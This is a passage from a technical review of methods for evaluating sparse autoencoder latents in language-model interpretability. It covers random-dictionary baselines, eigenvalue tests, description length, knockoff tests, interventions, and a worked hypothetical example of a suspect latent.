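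With this spread of frequencies, the most common 9% of factors account for about 59% of all activity, and so for about the same share of the variance. An SAE can therefore miss thousands of rare factors with little effect on its reconstruction. TopK recovered 43% of the factors, so the data were sufficient to find at least that many, and the other methods missed factors they could have found. The experiment does not show whether the data or the methods prevented recovery of the remaining 57%.

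The ranking of methods doesn't seem to be general. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) introduced a larger test with 16,384 factors in 768 dimensions, including hierarchies and correlations. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the factors best among the five types trained in that paper, which did not include TopK. When Korznikov and colleagues trained their four types on the same benchmark, Matryoshka came last, with an average best cosine of 0.31 at k = 20, compared with 0.64 for TopK. The two groups used different training settings and slightly different measures of recovery. A recovery rate of 7% to 9% therefore describes particular SAEs on particular data, and may depend heavily on how the researchers trained them.

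### Freezing half of the SAE

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues created three baselines by fixing part of an SAE at random values and training the rest:

- The frozen decoder keeps its random atoms, and only the encoder learns to use them.
- The soft-frozen decoder can adjust its atoms, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- The frozen encoder keeps random weights for detecting when each latent should be active, and learns only the thresholds and the atoms.

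They trained these on two layers of Gemma 2 and one of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens and 32 latents per dimension. They measured reconstruction and how well descriptions predicted the latents' activity, then ran two further tests. In the probing test, a classifier had to detect a labelled concept, such as a profession or a programming language, from the one or five most relevant latents. In the editing test, they learned which latents to swap between, say, "Paris" and "Tokyo" so that the model would place Paris in Japan but still answer that its people speak French.

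For BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2, with an L0 of 160, the average scores over three seeds were:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

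Descriptions predicted activity with an accuracy of 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one, where guessing would score 0.50.

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match trained SAEs, but in their main comparison they use the best baseline for each measure. No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder was the best at editing but clearly worse at probing, and the reverse was true of the frozen decoder. The frozen decoder also left 43% of the variance unexplained, almost three times as much as the trained SAE.

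With three seeds, across all layers and SAE types, the trained SAE scored significantly higher on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on probing in 21 and on editing in 20. The differences that were not significant could also be real, since three seeds give little power to detect small ones.

The editing score averages success at changing the target attribute and success at leaving other attributes alone, so an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. On Llama, one frozen-decoder SAE had zero explained variance and chance-level probing accuracy, yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. At layer 19 of Gemma 2, the scores also ranged only from 0.49 to 0.51. The baselines match trained SAEs there because hardly any of the edits work. Layer 12 is the only layer where both the trained and the soft-frozen SAE edited well.

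### How much a frozen SAE can learn

Each baseline is only partly random. Description and probing scores depend on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, and both frozen-decoder baselines have a fully trained encoder. The frozen-encoder baseline is therefore the stricter test for these two measures, and it did worse. Only about 30% of its latents had a description accuracy above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90. Those latents still show that a latent can have a good description even when its encoder was never trained.

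The frozen decoder in the table also depended partly on the data, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its atoms from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. The atoms therefore tended to point in directions in which the activations vary more. When they drew the atoms evenly from all directions instead, explained variance fell from 0.57 to 0.43.

The soft-frozen decoder can learn much more. If r is an atom's starting direction, the constraint allows it to become

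0.8r + 0.6u

for any direction u perpendicular to r. A random r is almost perpendicular to any given factor in 2,304 dimensions, so the atom can reach a cosine of about 0.6 with that factor. The best match among Gemma's 73,728 random atoms would be only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary factor lying within the permitted range of some atom is negligible, below 10⁻³¹⁵. That shows the soft-frozen SAE cannot contain close copies of the factors, but each atom can still have a large component along one. Since the encoder is free as well, a latent could even be active on exactly the right inputs.

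The stricter versions don't remove this possibility. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, an atom can still have a cosine of about 0.31 with a chosen factor. Under that limit, explained variance fell from 0.785 to 0.691, and the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681. The good scores of soft-frozen SAEs may therefore mean that the measures reward random structure, or that small adjustments to the atoms are enough to represent many real factors.

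Korznikov and colleagues chose this baseline because ordinary SAEs seem to learn similarly at first. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, while most of its atoms were still close to their starting directions.

The original abstract of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* ended with the claim that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised version instead presents the findings as a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". This narrower conclusion fits the evidence better, because a measure that cannot distinguish trained latents from random ones provides no evidence either way about whether the trained latents are meaningful.

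### Which measures are too weak

No published reply appears to dispute these experiments directly, but an audit of the same kinds of measure helps to explain them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran standard tests on one unchanged SAE with different seeds. For probing with one latent, scores from two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 to be reliably different. The trained SAE and the frozen decoder in the table differ by 0.029, although their scores are averages over three seeds. A version of the test with 113 data sets instead of five could reliably detect differences of 0.004.

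On synthetic data, probing accuracy did track the recovery of true atoms, but it neared its maximum while recovery was still imperfect. Probes using 16 latents detected single factors with over 99% accuracy for nearly every trained SAE, while the average cosine between the SAEs' atoms and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A useful measure must also score the right answer highly, as well as scoring random ones poorly. Chanin included an SAE with perfect atoms and codes, and a popular test of whether removing latents can remove a bias from a classifier ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

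More training data barely changes some scores. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE trained on 5 million tokens scored 0.648 for descriptions and 0.690 for editing, while one trained on 500 million scored 0.689 and 0.683. Both SAEs had an L0 above 1,700, though, so they were much less sparse than usual.

Work on satellite imagery shows how sparsity alone can produce a good score. In *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) decomposed vectors that represent 10-metre squares of imagery. They counted how many of 20 concept groups, such as water or cropland, each latent could help to detect. In a trained Matryoshka SAE, 88% of latents aligned with at most one group, compared with 89% when the decoder was random and frozen. The high percentage is therefore not strong evidence that the trained latents represent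 specific concepts.

The cutoff of 0.65 explains this. A latent that is active on a share q of a group's pixels and nowhere else has a detection score of 0.5 + q/2, so it reaches the cutoff only if q is at least 0.3. The average latent was active on only 1.6% of all pixels, so most latents matched no group and few could match several, whatever their atoms were.

The trained SAE did reconstruct the data better than the frozen one, leaving 2.7% of the variance unexplained compared with 22%. *TRAIL-UKB* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a network trained on medical histories. Sparse codes built from random directions beat the SAE on some measures of association with particular contexts, but left 67% of the variance unexplained, compared with 0.2% for the SAE. The network's own coordinates, with values below a threshold set to zero, were a stronger baseline. They matched explicit rules better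 than the SAE's latents did (0.75 against 0.70), but reconstructed the data badly.

An SAE that clearly outperforms a random dictionary has adapted to the data, but its dictionary can still be wrong. Atoms that mix correlated factors, or pairs of atoms tilted to fit noise, would also reconstruct the activations far better than random atoms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls correcting false positives a low bar and treats non-identifiability as the deeper problem. To support one trained dictionary over another, researchers need a measure that distinguishes them by something other than how closely they fit the activations.

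## Tests for individual factors

A dictionary can outperform every random baseline and still contain many bad atoms, so researchers also need to test each atom to decide whether to keep it. The oldest tests come from factor analysis, where analysts had to decide how many factors to keep.

### Counting factors by eigenvalues

An eigenvalue of the covariance matrix is the variance along one of the data's main directions. If the measurements are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, every true eigenvalue is 1, so an old rule keeps each direction with an eigenvalue above 1. But in a finite sample of pure noise, some direction always varies more than average by chance, so the largest eigenvalue is still above 1.

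Horn's parallel analysis, from 1965, estimates how large an eigenvalue chance can produce. Dobriban and Owen (2017), in *Deterministic parallel analysis*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Put the data in a table with a row for each of the N samples and a column for each measurement.
2. Shuffle every column separately, which keeps each measurement's values but destroys the correlations between measurements.
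3. Repeat the shuffle about 20 times and record the eigenvalues.
4. Keep the first factor if the largest real eigenvalue exceeds the largest shuffled ones. Then compare the second-largest eigenvalues, and so on, stopping at the first failure.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies this to AI models' scores on six benchmarks. The second eigenvalue was 1.49, so the old rule would have kept a second factor. Parallel analysis rejected the factor because 1.49 was below 1.92, the 95th percentile of the second eigenvalue across the shuffles.

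For large tables, random matrix theory can replace the shuffling. Noise with variance s² in every dimension produces eigenvalues up to about

s²·(1 + √(n/N))²

which is the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur distribution. Dobriban and Owen used data on 9,730 genetic variants in 1,043 people, each variant rescaled to variance 1. The edge there is 16.4, so a direction could have 16 times the average variance and still be noise.

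On these data, the number of factors depended heavily on the version of the test. Shuffling gave 212 factors, and using the edge gave 122. A third version subtracts each accepted factor and recalculates the edge. The edge fell every time, so the count rose to 1,042, the most the data allowed. A fourth version, which also requires a sample large enough to estimate a factor's direction accurately, kept four. Dobriban and Owen think the first three counts are too high. They consider the fourth cautious because they could see clusters of people in at least the first eight directions.

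The third version was meant to solve shadowing, in which one very strong factor raises the threshold for the rest. This happens because shuffling a column preserves all of its variance, including the part that comes from the strong factor. In Dobriban and Owen's simulations, the edge test began to miss a factor of strength 6 when another factor reached a strength of about 30. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Dimension under Heavy-Tailed and Mixed-Signals* (2026) likewise describes existing versions as sensitive to large signals. Dobriban (2017), in *Permutation methods for factor analysis and PCA*, proves that in certain models parallel analysis finds the large factors but not the smaller ones.

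None of these versions can count an overcomplete set of factors. A table with n columns has at most n nonzero eigenvalues, so a 768-dimensional layer can never yield more than 768 factors, however much data there is. The count can also be far too low. For the triangle of three atoms at 120 degrees, both eigenvalues are 1.5, and shuffling the columns changes them only by sampling error, so the test has no difference to detect.

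Researchers could still apply the edge to a single latent by collecting the inputs on which it is active, subtracting the other latents' contributions, and comparing the largest eigenvalue of the remainders (without subtracting their mean) with the edge. For 3,000 inputs in 768 dimensions, the edge is 2.27s². But a latent that fits only noise can pass this test, because its own activity determines which inputs are tested. Suppose a latent responds only to noise along its atom and is active on the 0.3% of inputs where that noise is strongest. On those inputs, the squared noise along the atom averages about 9.4s², well above the edge. Scoring on hidden coordinates, as in masked training, avoids this problem.

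### Counting bits

Description length can be used to decide whether to keep an atom. For one data vector, Fel and colleagues add up the bits needed to encode which atoms are active, how strong they are, the reconstruction error, and the dictionary itself, dividing the dictionary's bits by the number of vectors that share it. An atom is worth keeping if it reduces this total.

Ayonrinde and Pearce work through an example with a simpler formula that covers only the code:

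L0·(B + log₂m)

where B is the number of bits per strength. For a GPT-2 SAE with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits per strength, this is 65 × (7 + 14.6), or 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly at 7 bits each takes 5,376. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have one atom for every possible text of 128 tokens. Its L0 would be 1, but naming the atom would take 1,999 bits, for a total of 2,006. (The paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplied the two terms instead of adding them.) The sparsest code is therefore not the shortest.

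The comparison with the dense vector is biased toward the SAE, which explained only 93% of the variance, as Ayonrinde and Pearce acknowledge. A dense code with the same 7% error would also be much shorter. If the activations were Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, it would in theory need ½·log₂(1/0.07), or 1.9 bits, per dimension, which is about 1,470 bits in total. Unequal variances would lower this further. The SAE's code can also shrink, to about 1,100 bits, because the order of the active latents carries no information. The SAE's code may still be shorter, but by much less than a factor of four.

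By the same accounting, using an atom that only fits noise usually lengthens the description. If the noise is Gaussian with variance s² in each dimension, lowering the squared error by r saves r/(2s²·ln 2) bits. Encoding each use of an atom in this SAE takes 21.6 bits, so the atom has to remove about 30s² of squared error to shorten the description. On pure noise, an atom fixed in advance removes s² on average, which saves 0.7 bits. The best of 25,000 random atoms typically removes only about 17s², which saves 12 bits, so using it makes the description almost 10 bits longer. A larger dictionary doesn't change this, because the best of m random atoms saves at most roughly log₂m bits, which is also about how many bits it takes to identify that atom.

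The description-length criterion also rejects the pairs of atoms tilted to either side of a true atom. Such a pair removes 64% of the noise in the direction of the tilt, which saves 0.46 bits per use, but encoding which of the two atoms is active takes an extra bit.

Counting the bits needed to store the dictionary protects against overfitting a small sample. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (Ramírez and Sapiro, 2011) uses about ½·log₂N bits for each entry of an atom, where N is the number of samples, because more samples justify storing the entry more precisely. With 1,000 vectors in 100 dimensions, an atom takes about 500 bits to store, but one that reproduced the noise in a single vector would save only about 72. With hundreds of millions of activations, the dictionary adds a negligible number of bits per vector, and only the bits needed to encode how each vector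 uses the atoms still limit noise fitting.

These results depend on s², the assumed noise variance. If a researcher sets it to a quarter of the true value, the tilted pair seems to save 1.8 bits per use and passes. Neural activations have no measurement noise, so for them s² is a choice of how much error to tolerate. Fel and colleagues based that choice on task performance. They degraded activations from the image network DINOv3 and found that classification hardly suffered until only about 80% of the variance was left, while depth estimation needed about 90%.

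Description length can also favour a mixed atom. Suppose "French" and "poetry" are simple on-off factors, each present in 10% of texts. Ayonrinde and Pearce compare using one atom per factor with using three atoms that are never active together, in this example "French only", "poetry only" and "French poetry". If the two factors coincide by chance, in 1% of texts, two atoms take 0.94 bits per text and three take 0.95. If they coincide in 5% of texts, two atoms still take 0.94 bits but three take 0.86. Description length therefore favours the combined atom when the factors are strongly correlated, even if the network represents them separately. Counting active atoms is worse, because it favours the combined atom in both cases. On pictures of handwritten digits, the SAE with the shortest description used atoms that looked like pen strokes, while sparser SAEs used atoms closer to whole digits.

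The shortest description may be only slightly shorter than its rivals. Ramírez and Sapiro learned dictionaries for one photograph in three ways, by pruning a large dictionary and by two methods of adding atoms one at a time. The resulting dictionaries had 170, 34 and 20 atoms, with description lengths of 5.13, 5.19 and 5.22 bits per pixel. The description length varied by less than 2% even though the number of atoms varied eightfold.

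### Testing latents against decoys

If an SAE has thousands of latents, many will appear related to a given task by chance, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) introduces model-X knockoffs, a general method for limiting the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of selected variables that are irrelevant. A variable is irrelevant here if it provides no information about the outcome once all the others are known.

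The method gives every variable a decoy, called a knockoff. The researcher generates the decoys without looking at the outcome, in such a way that exchanging any variable with its decoy leaves their joint distribution unchanged. A model then predicts the outcome from the variables and decoys together. Let W be the weight of a variable minus the weight of its decoy, both in absolute value. For an irrelevant variable, W is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the number of large negative values gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are due to chance. For a target rate q, the researcher finds the smallest threshold t with

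(1 + number of variables with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

and keeps the variables with W of at least t.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied this to an SAE for Pythia-70M with 32,768 latents. He tested the 512 most active latents on 4,096 excerpts from film reviews, with q set at 10%. The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents passed. By the formula, at most 11 latents could have had a W of −0.158 or lower, since (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and (1 + 12)/129 is just over 10%.

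The guarantee requires the researcher to know the joint distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar treated it as Gaussian, which fits sparse codes poorly. One of his highest-ranked latents was active on only 5.2% of the excerpts, while a Gaussian decoy is almost never exactly zero. In *Robust inference with knockoffs*, Barber, Candès and Samworth (2018) prove that the false discovery rate can rise in proportion to the error in the assumed distribution. They also point to cases where decoys that match only the means and covariances fail on heavy-tailed data, and SAE latents are heavy-tailed. However, *Knockoffs for the mass* (2018) found the method remarkably robust to a wrong distribution in simulations. Researchers could check whether this holds for SAEs by simulating an outcome that depends on a few known latents and counting the false discoveries.

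Even with perfect decoys, the 10% would be an average over repeated experiments, not a limit on the errors among these 129. Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the latents represent noise or spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow. A latent for the Golden Gate Bridge could match a real factor very well and have nothing to do with whether a review is positive. The test may also have missed some relevant latents.

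Passing doesn't make a latent a true factor, either. A latent that mixes "boring" with "badly acted" would predict negative reviews very well. Both atoms of a tilted pair can pass if their factor is relevant, because each is active on inputs where the other is not. But two exact duplicates are both irrelevant by the definition, since each adds nothing once the other is known. Knockoffs therefore test whether a latent is relevant to a particular task, and the result depends on the task and on the other latents in the comparison.

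### Changing the activations

Interventions test whether the network uses a direction. Researchers ablate a latent by removing its contribution from the activations, or steer by adding a multiple of its atom, and then measure the change in the network's output. For a small change Δ in the activations, the average effect is approximately

average of Δ·g

where g is the gradient, which gives the sensitivity of the output to each activation. One backward pass through the network computes it for each prompt.

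Researchers usually choose which latents to intervene on by a discovery score, such as the correlation between a latent's activity and the behaviour of interest. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) show in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such scores generally do not determine the effect of an intervention. In their simplest example, two activations are always equal in the ordinary data, and the output depends only on the second. The first predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone has no effect. Researchers cannot detect this from the ordinary data.

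Guo and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B, with tasks such as naming capitals and simple arithmetic. In one case, Gemma gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a discovery method had ranked first barely changed this probability. Ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although it changed the activations only a quarter as much. They picked this example afterwards, but their overall results agree with it. When ablating a latent had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. A linear probe, which predicts the output from the latent's activity, did so in 17% to 35% of cases.

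The probe's figures are below 50% partly because a prediction of no change counted as wrong. The probe used only the last token of the prompt, and many latents were never active there but mattered at earlier tokens. Gradients predicted the effects of small steering steps almost exactly, but failed for most latents when the step was five times the latent's largest observed activation. Researchers therefore have to run a large intervention to know its effect.

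An effect on the output still doesn't show that a latent matches one factor. Suppose the atoms for "French" and "poetry" are perpendicular, and a unit step raises some output by 0.4 along the first and 0.2 along the second. A unit step in the direction halfway between them raises it by (0.4 + 0.2)/√2, or 0.42, which is more than a unit step along either atom. The direction with the largest effect is the gradient, which normally mixes every factor the output depends on. Ranking latents by effect is therefore a poor way to find a model's factors, though it is a good way to find latents for controlling the model.

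### Which test detects which fault

The table compares how these tests and three from earlier sections handle four faults. An atom may fit chance patterns in a small sample, or it may keep fitting noise even with more data. It may mix several factors, or be one of many equally good axes for the same subspace.

| Test | Fits the sample | Fits noise despite unlimited data | Mixes factors | Arbitrary axis |
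|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue edge | Yes, for up to n directions | No, if the latent selects the inputs | No | No |
| Description length | Yes | Yes, if s² is right | Only if the factors rarely coincide | Only if another axis gives shorter codes |
| Knockoffs | Only chance links to the task | No | No | No |
| Interventions | Partly, on new prompts | No | No | No |
| Masked coordinates | Yes, on new data | Yes, if the noise is independent | No | No |
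| Reappearance across seeds | Only if the runs use different data | Only if the atoms point in different directions | No, if every run learns the same mixture | Yes, unless the runs share a starting point |
| Random baselines | Partly, on new data | No | No | No |

In a hypothetical example, researchers have labelled one latent "French poetry" in an SAE with 24,576 latents on a 768-dimensional layer. The latent is active on 3,000 of a million new inputs, and its average squared strength is 40s².

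- *Eigenvalue edge.* The largest eigenvalue of the remainders is about 41s², far above both the edge of 2.27s² and the 9.4s² that selected noise could produce.
- *Masked coordinates.* Using the latent improves the prediction of hidden coordinates, so it isn't just fitting noise.
- *Description length.* Each use saves 29 bits and costs 22. Over 3,000 inputs, that saves about 22,000 bits, while storing the atom takes about 7,700.
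- *Knockoffs.* The latent passes when the task is to tell poems from prose and fails when it is to judge film reviews.
- *Interventions.* Steering with it makes French verse more likely, with a slightly larger effect than steering with "French" alone.
- *Reappearance across seeds.* Only two of nine other runs contain a match, but all nine have separate latents for "French" and "poetry".

The last result is the first to raise doubt about the latent, which could be a rare factor that most runs miss or a blend of two common ones. To find out, the researchers use the atoms from the other runs to plot the strength of "French" against the strength of "poetry" for each of the 3,000 inputs. The points spread across the plane, so the two strengths vary separately, and the researchers discard "French poetry" as a factor even though it passed nearly every other test.
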